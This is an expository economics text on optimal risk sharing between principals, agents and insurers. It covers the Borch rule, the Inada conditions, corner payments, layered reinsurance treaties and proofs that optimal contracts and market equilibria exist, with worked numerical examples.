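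The consumers' weighted marginal utilities must all equal the same number, m. For a given m, consumer i's share is the single amount yᵢ at which kᵢuᵢ′(yᵢ) = m, where kᵢ is the consumer's weight. As m rises from zero to infinity, every share shrinks and their sum falls continuously from infinity to zero, so the sum equals x at exactly one m. For example, if three people with logarithmic utility and weights of 1, 2 and 3 divide 60, their shares are 1/m, 2/m and 3/m. These add up to 60 when m = 0.1, so the three people receive 10, 20 and 30.

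Hara then applied the implicit function theorem, which gives conditions under which the solution of an equation varies smoothly with the equation's parameters. For two parties, the equation is G′(x − w) − λU′(w) = 0. The derivative of the left side with respect to w is −G″(x − w) − λU″(w), which is strictly positive if both second derivatives are negative. After a small change in x, exactly one small change in w therefore restores equality.

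The sharing rule is one step less smooth than the utility functions. If they have continuous second derivatives, the rule has a continuous first derivative, and if they have derivatives of every order, so does the rule. In the example with a logarithmic principal and a square-root agent, the solution is

w(x) = [(√(1 + λ²x) − 1)/λ]².

With λ = 0.1875, pay is 36 when the outcome is 100 and 35.47 when it is 99.

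Hara also found that each consumer's share rises with the total, tends to zero as the total tends to zero, and grows without bound as the total does. The last property depends on the limits at infinity, which aren't needed to find the payment for a single outcome. Suppose the agent has logarithmic utility and the principal has G(z) = √z + z/100, so that G′ never falls below 0.01. The Borch rule gives w = λ/G′(x − w), which is always less than 100λ. With λ = 1, the agent would receive less than 100 even if the outcome were a million.

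The highest weighted sum of utilities that the group can reach is a function of the total. Hara calls this function the *representative consumer's* utility function. Its slope is m, and it is strictly concave and satisfies the Inada conditions when the members' utility functions do. A group that shares risk optimally can therefore be treated as one person in a larger sharing arrangement, and the same argument gives a unique payment to the group.

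### Common utility functions

Whether a utility function satisfies the conditions depends on the amounts of money for which one defines it, as well as on its formula. In this table a, b and d are positive constants, and a is not 1:

| Utility, U(w) | Marginal utility, U′(w) | Limit as w falls to 0 | Limit as w grows | Amounts on which both conditions hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic: ln w | 1/w | Infinity | 0 | w > 0 |
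| Power: w^(1−a)/(1 − a) | w^(−a) | Infinity | 0 | w > 0 |
| Square-root: √w | 1/(2√w) | Infinity | 0 | w > 0 |
| Exponential: −e^(−bw) | be^(−bw) | b | 0 | All real numbers |
| Quadratic: w − w²/(2d) | 1 − w/d | 1 | Reaches 0 at w = d, then negative | w < d, with the upper limit at d |
| ln(1 + w) | 1/(1 + w) | 1 | 0 | w > −1 |
| Linear: w | 1 | 1 | 1 | None |

The conditions concern the slope of the utility function rather than its level. As pay w falls to zero, marginal utility tends to infinity under both ln w and √w, even though ln w tends to minus infinity and √w tends to 0. Under square-root utility, raising pay from 0 to 0.01 adds 0.1 to utility, as much as raising it from 100 to 102.01.

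The condition at infinity also doesn't require marginal utility to reach zero at any point. Square-root utility satisfies the condition, although it has no upper bound and a person with it always prefers more money, unlike what the term "saturation effect", used as a comparison in Aase's 1993 article on reinsurance, might suggest.

According to Hara, a function with constant absolute risk aversion, such as the exponential, can satisfy the conditions only if its domain is the whole real line. A quadratic function can satisfy them only for amounts below some finite d. Above d, more money would make the person worse off, so quadratic utility sensibly describes only people who will never have that much.

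Allowing negative pay gives the equation a solution, but the contract may be impractical. If a farm worker has to pay the owner 22.43, the worker must have the money and a court must be willing to enforce the debt. If pay cannot be negative, the exponential function fails the Inada condition at the lower limit.

An interior solution can exist even when the Inada conditions fail. Suppose both parties have the utility function ln(1 + money), the outcome is 100, and neither party may end up with less than zero. Then R(w) = (1 + w)/(101 − w), which runs from 1/101 to 101 instead of from zero to infinity. The Borch rule has an interior solution for every λ between 1/101 and 101. If λ = 0.75, for example, the agent receives 42.71.

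Aase made a similar point about a market of insurers, using exponential utility and functions of the form ln(β + αx). Both have finite marginal utility at zero, yet he could solve Borch's equations explicitly. He described his conditions for the existence and uniqueness of a market equilibrium, which include both Inada limits, as "far from necessary". Hara's remark that an interior optimum would not be guaranteed without the Inada condition is consistent with this, because the conditions guarantee an interior payment for every positive weight, while a particular contract needs one only for its own λ.

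### From growth theory to utility functions

The Inada conditions originally described production rather than people's preferences. They are named after the economist Ken-Ichi Inada, who published *On a Two-Sector Model of Economic Growth* in 1963. Kamihigashi (2003) points out in *Almost Sure Convergence to Zero in Stochastic Growth Models* that Inada was following an article Hirofumi Uzawa had published the same year, and that neither gave an economic justification for the conditions.

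In growth theory, f(k) is output per worker when each worker has capital k, and f′(k) is the marginal product of capital, the extra output from one more unit. The Inada conditions require f′(k) to tend to infinity as k falls to zero and to zero as k grows without bound. Färe and Primont state them for total output, with separate limits for the marginal products of capital and labour.

Their purpose in that setting is much the same as in risk sharing. Greiner's encyclopedia entry *Inada Conditions* describes a standard growth model in which capital per worker changes by

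s × f(k) − (n + δ) × k,

where s is the share of output that people save, n is the growth rate of the labour force and δ is the rate at which capital wears out. Concavity and the two limits ensure that saving exceeds the capital needed to keep k constant when k is small, and falls short of it when k is large. The two are equal at exactly one positive k, the *steady state*. If f(k) = √k, s = 0.2 and n + δ = 0.1, the steady state is k = 4. As with R(w), the limits guarantee a crossing and concavity prevents a second one.

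Greiner includes f(0) = 0, a positive slope and strict concavity among the Inada conditions. Aase uses the name for the limit at zero. In risk sharing, it is clearer to use the name only for the two limits and to state concavity separately, because the limits and concavity serve different purposes.

Utility functions entered the same models when economists began to ask how much a society ought to save. Tjalling Koopmans's contribution to *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* evaluates growth by the utility people get from consumption over time. The utility function is increasing and strictly concave at all positive levels of consumption, so an extra unit of consumption adds more utility for a poor generation than for a rich one. Once production and utility were in the same model, it was easy to place similar limits on both. By 1993, Aase was applying these limits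 to insurance companies' utility functions.

Kamihigashi doubts that the condition at zero is realistic for production, because it implies that a single machine could produce any amount of output if enough people worked with it. Three workers on eight-hour shifts can keep a machine running all day. Six or twelve may run it somewhat better because they are less tired, but extra workers beyond that add little.

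The condition is easier to defend for utility. Someone with almost nothing to live on may place a very high value on a little more money. But this argument is about a person's total wealth, and w is only the pay from one contract. A worker with logarithmic utility and savings of 1,000 has U(w) = ln(1000 + w), so marginal utility at zero pay is only 0.001. (The function ln(1 + w) in the table describes a worker with savings of 1.) If the owner has logarithmic utility and no other wealth, and the harvest brings in 100, R equals 10 at zero pay. A positive payment can then satisfy the Borch rule only if λ is greater than 10.

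## Optimal payments when a limit fails or payments are capped

Suppose λ is 5 in the case of the owner with a harvest of 100 and the worker with savings of 1,000. The Borch rule then gives a payment of −83.3, so the worker should pay the owner 83.3. If pay cannot be negative, the best payment is zero. R is already 10 at zero pay, twice λ, so any positive payment would lower the weighted sum.

A *corner payment* like this one does not satisfy the Borch rule as an equation, but it does satisfy an inequality. The weighted sum, as before, rises with pay while R is below λ and falls once R is above it. If the contract must keep pay between a lower and an upper bound, the best payment meets one of these conditions:

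- R(w) = λ, with pay strictly between the bounds;
- R(w) ≥ λ, with pay at the lower bound;
- R(w) ≤ λ, with pay at the upper bound.

These are the *Kuhn–Tucker conditions* for the problem, which extend Lagrange's method to inequality constraints. With concave utility functions they are sufficient as well as necessary. At the lower bound, for example, pay can only rise. If it rises by d > 0, the weighted sum increases by at most d[λU′(w) − G′(x − w)], by the tangent-line argument used earlier. This bound is zero or negative when R(w) ≥ λ.

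For two parties and a given λ, the optimal payment is the one that solves the Borch rule if it lies within the bounds, and the nearer bound otherwise.

### An agent who receives nothing in poor outcomes

Suppose the principal has logarithmic utility, the agent has utility U(w) = 1 − e^(−w) with weight λ = 0.5, and pay cannot be negative. The agent's marginal utility, e^(−w), is only 1 at zero pay, so the Inada condition at zero fails. Starting from zero pay, a small increase raises the weighted sum of utilities by 0.5 per unit through the agent and lowers it by 1/x per unit through the principal, where x is the outcome. The loss is larger than the gain when x is below 2, so the agent receives nothing until the outcome exceeds 2.

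Above 2 the Borch rule holds as an equation, 1/(x − w) = 0.5e^(−w), or

x = w + 2e^w.

| Outcome, x | R at zero pay | Agent's pay | Principal keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 2.70 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 3.45 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.45 | 8.55 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 3.87 | 96.13 |

If the agent had logarithmic utility, the agent would receive a third of every outcome at the same λ, however small the outcome. If the agent with exponential utility could pay the principal, the equation would also have a solution at x = 1, a payment of −0.37. The corner therefore requires both finite marginal utility and the floor on pay.

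The threshold in this example is 1/λ, so a higher weight on the agent lowers it. If the outcome can never fall below the threshold, the floor has no effect on the contract.

### Deductibles and options

The payout on an insurance policy with a deductible has a similar shape. The insurer pays nothing on losses up to the deductible and pays the excess on larger ones. Likewise, a call option, the right to buy an asset at a fixed price, is worth nothing at expiry if the asset's price is below that price, and is worth the difference if it is above.

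The resemblance is exact if the agent is risk-neutral. With U(w) = w and everything else unchanged, the Borch rule is 1/(x − w) = 0.5, so the principal should keep 2. The principal keeps the whole outcome up to 2, and the agent takes any excess. The agent gets 2 when the outcome is 4 and 8 when it is 10, like the holder of an option with a fixed price of 2. The principal gets the same share as a lender who is owed 2 and can collect only from the outcome. The threshold is the same as in the table because marginal utility at zero pay is 1 in both cases. But the risk-averse agent's marginal utility falls as pay rises, so that agent's share of each extra unit falls from about a third just above the threshold to a tenth when the outcome is 10.

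Gerber derived both shapes from one theorem about companies that limit their payments to one another. In one case, a risk-averse company pays a dividend to a risk-neutral partner and cannot ask the partner for money. The risk-averse company should keep its surplus up to a fixed level and pay out the rest.

In the other case, a risk-averse insurer buys cover from a risk-neutral reinsurer and will pay no more than a premium P. The best contract guarantees the insurer a minimum result, a, before subtracting the premium. Suppose P is 10, a is 60 and the insurer has 100 before claims. With claims of 20, it receives nothing and ends with 70 after the premium. With claims of 70, it has 30 left, the reinsurer adds 30, and it ends with 50. The insurer bears the first 40 of claims as a deductible. Gerber credits this result to Arrow. Without the limit on what the insurer pays, the reinsurer would absorb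 good results as well as bad ones.

Optimal insurance can take forms other than a deductible. Golubin studied a market in which an insurer contracts with each customer but the customers cannot share risk among themselves. The optimal policies there involve coinsurance, in which the insurer and the customer each bear part of a loss.

### A principal who cannot pay more than the outcome

An upper bound on pay matters when the principal has no money beyond the output. Suppose a risk-neutral owner's harvest brings in 200 or 50 with equal probability, and the worker has square-root utility and a reservation utility of 8. A fixed wage of 64 would be optimal, but the owner cannot pay it when the harvest brings in only 50.

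The worker should then receive the whole 50 in the bad year and 79.73 in the good one. These payments give the worker utilities of 7.07 and 8.93, which average 8. In the good year R equals λ, at 17.9. In the bad year R is only 14.1, so a higher payment would be better if the owner had the money. The bound costs the owner 0.86 on average, because the worker needs compensation for variable pay.

The bound applies only in the bad year, but it also changes pay in the good year. The shortcut of moving a payment to the nearer bound works for a fixed λ, but here λ has risen from 16 to 17.9 to keep the worker's expected utility at 8.

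### When the weighted sum has no maximum

If pay has no upper bound, the Inada condition at infinity can matter more. Suppose the principal is risk-neutral with unlimited funds and the agent has U(w) = w + √w. This function is strictly concave, and its marginal utility, 1 + 1/(2√w), tends to infinity as pay falls to zero. However high pay goes, though, marginal utility stays above 1. The weighted sum is

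x − w + λ(w + √w) = x + (λ − 1)w + λ√w.

If λ is 1 or more, this sum grows without bound as pay rises. For example, with λ = 1, a payment of 100 adds 10 to the sum and a payment of 10,000 adds 100. A higher payment is always better, so there is no optimal payment, even at a corner.

When λ is below 1 there is a best payment, w = [λ/(2(1 − λ))]², but it rises steeply as λ approaches 1:

| λ | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
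|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best payment | 0.25 | 20.25 | 2,450 | 249,500 |

The failure matters little for the principal's original problem, because no participation constraint in this example produces the weights that cause trouble. An agent whose reservation utility is 110 will accept a sure payment of 100, and that payment is optimal, with λ equal to 0.952. Any higher reservation utility also leads to a finite payment and a λ below 1. The troublesome weights might still arise if a planner chose them first, when deciding how much each party's welfare should count.

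Capping the payment ensures that a maximum exists again. If the principal can pay no more than the outcome x and λ is 1 or more, then R is below λ at every permitted payment, so the agent receives the whole outcome.

### DuMouchel's weaker condition

The Inada conditions ensure that marginal utility takes every positive value, which is more than the Borch rule needs. Lemaire's *Exchange de risques entre assureurs et theorie des jeux* gives a weaker condition from DuMouchel's 1968 article. A Pareto-optimal treaty exists if the utility functions are differentiable and some choice of weights makes the ranges of the weighted marginal utilities overlap. For a principal and an agent, the ranges overlap if G′ and λU′ have at least one value in common.

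To see why an overlap is enough, suppose the contract allows payments of any size in either direction. As each party's money increases from minus infinity to plus infinity, the principal's marginal utility falls from 5 towards 2 and the agent's from 3 towards 1. Neither party satisfies either Inada condition, but with λ = 1 the two ranges overlap between 2 and 3.

Hara's argument still works if m, the common value of the weighted marginal utilities, stays within the overlap, strictly between 2 and 3. As m rises towards 3, the agent's amount falls without limit while the principal's stays finite. As m falls towards 2, the principal's amount grows without limit while the agent's stays finite. So for any outcome x, some m makes the two amounts add up to x.

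The same argument works for any λ between 2/3 and 5. With λ = 6, the agent's weighted marginal utility is always above 6 and the principal's is always below 5, so moving another unit to the agent always raises the weighted sum, which therefore has no maximum. The failure with U(w) = w + √w has the same cause. There, G′ is always 1 and λU′ is always above λ, so they can be equal only if λ is less than 1.

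Under the Inada conditions, both ranges run from zero to infinity, so they overlap for every positive weight. The conditions are therefore sufficient for an interior solution, but not necessary. Aase used DuMouchel's condition in his 1993 proof of the Borch rule, where he needed a solution to exist for only one set of weights.

When payments are bounded, the optimal payment may be at a bound even if the ranges of G′ and λU′ overlap. In the example with the threshold of 2, G′ can take any positive value and λU′ any value up to 0.5, yet the agent gets nothing when the outcome is 1. For a given outcome, the optimal payment is interior exactly when λ lies between the values of R at the two bounds.

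### Utility functions with a kink

DuMouchel's condition also requires the utility functions to have a slope at every point. Lemaire, who saw no economic justification for this requirement, gave an example in which one company's utility has a kink and the equations have no admissible solution.

A kink in the agent's utility has a similar effect in a contract. Suppose the principal has logarithmic utility, λ is 0.02, and the agent's marginal utility is 1 for pay below 20 and 0.5 for pay above 20. If the outcome is 100, R jumps from 0.0125 to 0.025 as pay rises past 20, so it never equals λ and no payment satisfies the rule.

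There is still a best payment, 20, because R is below λ for lower payments and above λ for higher ones. The same is true of every outcome from 70 to 120, so pay stays at 20 throughout. Below 70 the principal keeps 50 and the agent gets the rest, and above 120 the principal keeps 100. A kink in the agent's utility can therefore fix pay over a range of outcomes even though the principal is risk-averse.

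This contract does not satisfy Lemaire's own version of the Borch rule, which uses the slope just to the right of each point. Accepting any slope between those on the two sides of the kink fixes this. Kaluszka's *An Extension of the Gerber-Bühlmann-Jewell Conditions for Optimal Risk Sharing* allows this in a general theorem that also covers bounds on payments and constraints on premiums.

### Limits on what each company pays

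Gerber's theorem covers any number of companies, each of which may cap what it will pay towards the others' losses. For given weights, let M be the highest weighted marginal utility in the group. An exchange is Pareto optimal if every company whose weighted marginal utility is below M is paying its maximum. Moving more money from these companies to one at M would raise the weighted sum of utilities, but their caps prevent it. If no company sets a cap, the weighted marginal utilities must all equal M, which is the Borch rule.

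With several companies, solving the Borch rule and then cutting back any payment that exceeds its limit would leave shares that no longer add up to the total. Gerber's procedure sets those payments at their limits, divides what remains among the other companies, and checks the limits again.

For example, suppose three companies have the same exponential utility function and equal weights, so without limits they would split the total equally. Their results are 90, 40 and −10. The first will pay at most 30 and the second at most 5.

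| Step | Company 1 | Company 2 | Company 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own result | 90 | 40 | −10 |
| Equal split | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Company 1 held to its limit | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Company 2 also held to its limit | 60 | 35 | 25 |

In an equal split the second company would pay nothing. Once the first has reached its limit, the second would have to pay 10, above its limit of 5. The third company ends up with 25 and has the highest marginal utility, as the theorem requires. The procedure always ends after a finite number of steps, because a company that has reached its limit stays there.

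### Sharing by layers

Buhlmann and Jewell wanted limits for a different reason. When companies with exponential utility share claims without bounds, each takes a fixed percentage of the total and also makes or receives a fixed side payment. Some companies must then pay others even in a year with no claims. To prevent this, Buhlmann and Jewell required every company's share of the claims to be at least zero, with an optional upper bound.

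The optimal treaties divide the total claims into layers. Each company has a weighted marginal cost of bearing losses, which rises as its losses grow. The company with the lowest such cost at zero losses bears the first claims alone. Once its marginal cost reaches that of another company at zero losses, the second company starts to share the claims, and others join in the same way as claims grow. The contract with the threshold of 2 applies the same pattern to gains: the principal takes the first 2 alone and shares the rest with the agent.

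With exponential utility, the companies active in a layer share it in proportion to their *risk tolerance*, the reciprocal of absolute risk aversion. Suppose one company has a risk tolerance of 10, another has 30, and the second joins when claims reach 20. The first bears all claims up to 20 and a quarter of any excess. If claims are 60, each company bears 30. If the first company's losses are also capped at 30, the second bears all claims above 60.

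Buhlmann and Jewell calculated an example with five companies whose risk tolerances are 1, 5, 15, 50 and 100. Total claims average 1 but can be very large. They set the boundaries between layers using a fairness condition, which requires each company's average share of the claims to equal the average claims it brought to the pool.

| Total claims | Tolerance 1 | Tolerance 5 | Tolerance 15 | Tolerance 50 | Tolerance 100 |
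|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.063 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.063 to 0.28 | 16.7% | 83.3% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.28 to 0.71 | 4.8% | 23.8% | 71.4% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.71 to 0.95 | 1.4% | 7.0% | 21.1% | 70.4% | 0 |
| Above 0.95 | 0.6% | 2.9% | 8.8% | 29.2% | 58.5% |

Each row shows how the companies divide the claims within that layer. Without the lower bound, the percentages in the last row would apply to all claims, and the company with a tolerance of 100 would receive a fixed 0.285 from the pool every year for bearing so much of the risk. With the bound, it is compensated instead by paying nothing until claims are large.

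Unlike Gerber's limits, the lower bound of zero preserves the mutuality principle, because it is the same whichever company's customers suffered the losses.

As one company's risk tolerance becomes very large compared with the others', it takes nearly all of the top layer and acts as a reinsurer, and the deductible is the point where that layer starts. Buhlmann and Jewell thought their model could explain why insurers of different sizes form interlocking hierarchies of pools. They supported this with calculated examples but did not test it on actual treaties. They also expected real pools to use fewer layers than the theory prescribes, because a company that bears 0.6% of the largest claims adds paperwork but takes on very little risk.

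## From single payments to a whole contract: the weight and the existence of an optimum

For a given weight λ, the Borch rule determines the payment in each outcome. But the principal starts from the agent's reservation utility, Ū, and has to find the weight that gives the agent that utility.

### Finding the weight

A higher weight λ means higher pay in every outcome, because the ratio R(w) = G′(x − w)/U′(w) rises with pay and must equal λ. The agent's expected utility therefore rises with λ. If expected utilities are finite, this rise is continuous, so exactly one weight delivers any given level of the agent's expected utility between its lower and upper limits.

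Suppose the outcome is 100 or 50 with equal probability, the principal has logarithmic utility and the agent has square-root utility:

| λ | Pay when x = 100 | Pay when x = 50 | Agent's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5.6 | 1.5 | 1.79 |
| 0.1875 | 36.0 | 12.4 | 4.76 |
| 0.323 | 54.4 | 21.4 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 81.9 | 37.7 | 7.60 |
| 5 | 96.1 | 47.3 | 8.34 |

If the agent's reservation utility is 6, the weight λ is 0.323. As λ grows, the agent's expected utility approaches 8.54, the value to the agent of receiving the whole outcome, so no contract can attract an agent whose reservation utility is 9. An agent with a reservation utility of zero will work for nothing, so the principal pays zero in every outcome, but no positive λ leads to that contract.

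Even a principal with unlimited funds may be unable to satisfy the agent if the agent's utility has a ceiling. The function U(w) = −1/w satisfies both Inada conditions but stays below zero however high pay goes. Suppose the agent could earn a sure 1 elsewhere, which gives a utility of −1, and the work reduces the agent's utility by V(a). Pay must then provide utility of −1 + V(a). A sure payment of 2 is enough if V(a) is 0.5, but the agent needs 10 if V(a) is 0.9 and 100 if it is 0.99. If V(a) is 1 or more, no amount of money is enough.

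### Infinite expected utility

When there are finitely many outcomes, all positive, and the Inada conditions hold, an optimal contract exists unless the reservation utility is unsuitable. With infinitely many outcomes, an optimum may also fail to exist because expected utility can be infinite even when each payment is reasonable.

Suppose both parties have logarithmic utility and the outcome is 4 with probability 1/2, 16 with probability 1/4, 256 with probability 1/8, 65,536 with probability 1/16, and so on. Each outcome is the square of the one before, so its logarithm doubles while its probability halves. The expected logarithm is therefore infinite, because each of the infinitely many outcomes adds the same positive amount to it.

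If the agent takes a fraction s of the outcome, the agent's expected utility is ln s plus the expected logarithm of the outcome, so it is infinite for every s. The principal's is infinite too. Each fraction satisfies the Borch rule, with λ = s/(1 − s), but none is best. The agent's expected utility is the same with 1% of the outcome as with 99%, although 99% pays more in every case. The participation constraint doesn't narrow the choice of λ, because every fraction satisfies it. The problem disappears if the outcome has an upper limit, however large.

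A contract can also satisfy the Borch rule in every outcome without being Pareto optimal when expected utilities are minus infinity. Suppose both parties have the utility function −2^(1/w), which is strictly concave and satisfies both Inada conditions. The outcome is 1/n with probability 2/3ⁿ, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. An equal split satisfies the rule with λ = 1, but gives each party an expected utility of minus infinity. Giving everything to one party raises that party's expected utility to −4 and leaves the other's at minus infinity, so the equal split is not Pareto optimal.

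Kramkov (2013) describes counterexamples of this kind in *Existence and uniqueness of Arrow-Debreu equilibria with consumptions in L⁰₊*. The usual proof that the rule is sufficient compares weighted sums of expected utilities, and this comparison fails if both sums are minus infinity. Kramkov therefore counts an allocation as Pareto optimal only if everyone's expected utility is finite. With that restriction, the Pareto-optimal allocations are again those that maximise a weighted sum of utilities in every outcome.

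### When no weight fits

In *A Convex Stochastic Optimization Problem Arising from Portfolio Selection*, Jin, Xu and Zhou (2007) found similar failures for an investor who divides a budget among possible outcomes. Money in each outcome has a price, ξ, and a plan that pays w costs E[ξw]. The same mathematics applies to a contract if pay is too small to affect the principal's marginal utility. That marginal utility then acts as the price, and the Borch rule becomes ξ = λU′(w).

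The utility functions in their examples all satisfy both Inada conditions, so each outcome has exactly one payment for every λ. In one example, utility is √w and ξ has an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. The rule gives a payment of λ²/(4ξ²), which costs λ²/(4ξ). But ξ is close to zero often enough that the average of 1/ξ is infinite, so the plan has an infinite cost for every positive λ, and no weight fits a finite budget.

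The investor's expected utility has no upper limit in this case. With a budget of 1, the investor could pay nothing in outcomes where the price ξ is below 0.01 and make payments proportional to 1/ξ² in the others, for an expected utility of about 2.0. Lowering the cutoff to a millionth raises expected utility to 3.6, and lowering it to a trillionth raises it to 5.2. It keeps rising slowly as the cutoff falls further.

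In another example, Jin and colleagues give the price a lognormal distribution, a common assumption in finance, and construct a utility function to go with it. An optimal plan exists for budgets up to about 0.645. Above that, expected utility has a finite upper limit that no plan reaches. The investor can always get closer to it by moving the surplus into rarer outcomes in which money is cheaper.

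Even a weight that fits the budget does not guarantee an optimum. Jin and colleagues also give an example in which utility is logarithmic for large amounts and every budget has a weight, but expected utility is infinite. One therefore has to check that expected utility is finite as well as solve for λ.

Two of their results make the checking easier. First, if the price never falls below some positive number, every budget has exactly one optimal plan. The second result uses *relative risk aversion*, −wU″(w)/U′(w), which measures dislike of risks that are proportional to the amount at stake. If relative risk aversion stays above some positive number as w grows, we only need to check that expected utility is finite for a single weight, such as λ = 1. Power utility functions such as √w meet both conditions of the second result when the price is lognormal.

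### A complete proof for exponential utility

Martin and Réveillac proved that an optimum exists for exponential utilities without first assuming that a suitable λ exists. Let α be the principal's absolute risk aversion and β the agent's. The agent's effort costs k in money, and the agent will accept any contract that is at least as good as a sure amount c after that cost. Define

M = e^(−α(x − w)) and N = e^(−β(w − k)).

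These are the two parties' utilities without their minus signs, so each party wants a low average. Higher pay raises M and lowers N. The proof combines them in such a way that pay cancels:

M^(β/(α+β)) × N^(α/(α+β)) = e^(−ρ(x − k)), where ρ = αβ/(α + β).

By Hölder's inequality, the average of the product on the left is no larger than the product of the averages of M and N, raised to the same powers. Solving for the average of M gives the form that Martin and Réveillac use, the *reverse Hölder inequality*:

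E[M] ≥ E[e^(−ρ(x − k))]^((α+β)/β) × E[N]^(−α/β).

Participation requires E[N] to be at most e^(−βc). Because E[N] is raised to a negative power, the right-hand side is smallest when E[N] equals e^(−βc). This minimum doesn't depend on the contract, and no acceptable contract can bring E[M] below it, so any acceptable contract that reaches it is optimal.

A contract reaches the bound only if both inequalities hold with equality. For Hölder's inequality, this requires M/N to be the same in every outcome. The parties' marginal utilities are αM and βN, so their ratio is then also constant, which is the Borch rule. With exponential utilities, the rule makes pay linear in x, w = αx/(α + β) + b. Equality in the participation constraint fixes the intercept b. Exactly one contract meets both requirements, so the optimum exists and is unique.

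Substituting the straight line into E[N] = e^(−βc) and taking logarithms gives

b = c + k + (1/β) ln E[e^(−ρx)].

In Martin and Réveillac's general theorem, the logarithmic term for the random part of the outcome mistakenly has a minus sign. Their example with a normally distributed outcome has the correct plus sign. If the random part averages zero, its logarithmic term is positive and grows with risk, so the plus sign raises fixed pay to compensate the agent for bearing more risk.

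Suppose α = 0.01, β = 0.03, c = 30, effort costs nothing, and the outcome is 100 or 50 with equal probability. The intercept is 11.83, so pay is 36.83 or 24.33, which the agent values as much as a sure payment of 30. With the wrong sign, pay would be 1.17 lower in both outcomes, and the agent would refuse the contract.

The principal's certainty equivalent is 42.67, compared with 41.91 under flat pay of 30. The two parties' certainty equivalents sum to 72.67, which is the value of the whole outcome to a person with absolute risk aversion ρ. If the agent's alternative improves by 1, the principal pays 1 more in every outcome and the sum stays the same.

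This also makes the loss from the wrong effort easy to calculate. Martin and Réveillac consider a firm that has to halve the agent's effort because business is slow. In the earlier example, where the best effort is 10, cutting effort to 5 reduces the gain after costs from 5 to 3.75. The principal's certainty equivalent falls by the same 1.25, whatever either party's attitude to risk. Martin and Réveillac also extend the theorem to effort that continues over a period. The best effort is then constant, and pay depends only on the final outcome.

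The theorem allows unbounded outcomes, but E[e^(−ρx)] must be finite. Suppose the parties must share an exponentially distributed loss. With the same α and β, the principal could bear the whole loss with finite expected utility only if its average were below 100, and the agent only if it were below 33.3. By sharing the loss, they can both have finite expected utility as long as the average is below 133.3. At or above that level, the inequality implies that every contract leaves at least one of them with an expected utility of minus infinity.

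### Bonuses at different dates

When a contract allows several payments, the first best can also depend on discount rates and on how long the contract lasts. *Contracting with discretionary bonuses* (Alonso Alvarez, Ekren and Huang, 2025) studies a risk-neutral principal who can choose the dates of up to N bonuses and makes a final payment when the contract ends. A payment of w gives the agent utility of w^(1/γ), with γ > 1. The agent discounts future utility at rate r, and the principal discounts future money at rate d.

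In the first best, the principal should pay early if γr is greater than d and late if it is smaller. To be worth the same to the agent today, a bonus paid a year later must provide e^r times as much utility, which takes e^(γr) times as much money. With square-root utility (γ = 2) and r = 3%, a year's delay requires about 6% more money. If d is 5%, the principal should pay early, even though the agent is more patient than the principal. If d is 8%, the principal should wait as long as possible, so the length of the contract determines when the agent gets paid. Alonso Alvarez and colleagues give an exact formula for the principal's value when γr = d, and upper and lower bounds for other cases.

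The number of bonuses matters because the model applies the utility function to each payment separately. Without discounting or transaction costs, the principal can provide a utility of 8 with one payment of 64, four payments of 4 or 64 payments of 1/64, at a total cost of 64, 16 or 1 respectively. If the number of bonuses had no limit, the principal could bring the cost arbitrarily close to zero but never to zero, so there would be no optimal contract.

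Alonso Alvarez and colleagues proved that with a fixed number of bonuses, the principal cannot reach the theoretical maximum of full effort for no pay. They found that the principal's value may approach this maximum as the number of bonuses grows. This depends on the agent enjoying each payment as it arrives. An agent who could save would gain much less from receiving the same sum in smaller payments.

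### Several sets of weights in a market

A group of equals has no reservation utility to fix its weights, so it needs another criterion. Each set of weights still gives only one division, but more than one set may meet the criterion.

One way to choose the division is to let the insurers trade at market prices. In Aase's 1993 model, each insurer maximises expected utility, provided its final position costs no more than its initial portfolio. By Aase's theorem, an equilibrium exists if the insurers are strictly risk-averse, their utility functions satisfy both Inada conditions, and the total lies between two positive constants. The equilibrium satisfies the Borch rule, and the common weighted marginal utility serves as the price of money in each outcome.

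The weights are unique, up to a common factor, if y·u′(y) also never falls for any insurer as that insurer's final amount, y, rises. This condition holds for logarithmic and square-root utility but not for −1/y. If the utility function has a second derivative, the condition means that relative risk aversion never exceeds 1, as Kramkov notes.

If money in bad years becomes more expensive, a person who meets the condition spends no more on it, and so has at least as much left for good years. A more risk-averse person may spend more on it, which leaves less for good years. Several prices may then balance supply and demand.

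For example, suppose farm A yields 24 in a good year and nothing in a bad one, while farm B yields 3 in a bad year and nothing in a good one. Good years are 8,192 times as likely as bad years. The marginal utilities are y⁻⁴ for farmer A and y⁻⁸ for farmer B, so their relative risk aversions are 4 and 8. The market has these three equilibria:

| Price of 1 in a bad year, in good-year money | A, bad year | A, good year | B, bad year | B, good year |
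|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.07 | 2.23 | 21.60 | 0.77 | 2.40 |
| 8 | 1 | 16 | 2 | 8 |
| 1,581 | 0.015 | 0.88 | 2.985 | 23.12 |

All three divisions satisfy the Borch rule and both farmers' budgets. At a price of 8, for instance, A gives up 8 in good years to receive 1 in bad years. The division of income depends heavily on which equilibrium the market reaches.

Without the condition on y·u′(y), equilibrium need not be unique, as the two farms show, although Aase stated in 2008 that it is. Aase's proof examines how the group's total excess demand changes with the weights. But the shares add up to the total for every set of weights, so this excess demand is always zero, whatever the number of equilibria. Kramkov remarks that equilibrium is not unique in general, and proves that it is unique if all members but one meet the condition and each member's expected utility from any fixed fraction of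 the total is finite. With two people, therefore, only one needs to meet the condition.

Aase's condition is not necessary either, since it fails for exponential utility, where his explicit solution is the only equilibrium.

Kramkov also found the exact condition for an equilibrium to exist when utilities satisfy the Inada conditions, the total X is always positive and everyone brings something to the market. There must be a way to divide X into shares yᵢ that gives every member i a finite expected utility and a finite E[uᵢ′(yᵢ)X]. Suppose all members have marginal utility y⁻ᵃ and X is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. An equilibrium exists if a is below 2.

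Aase's 2008 theorem covers only values of a below 1/2 in this example, and he concluded that logarithmic utility (a = 1) would rule out an equilibrium. His result differs from Kramkov's because Aase required prices that give a finite value to every claim with finite variance, while Kramkov required only that the total have a finite value.

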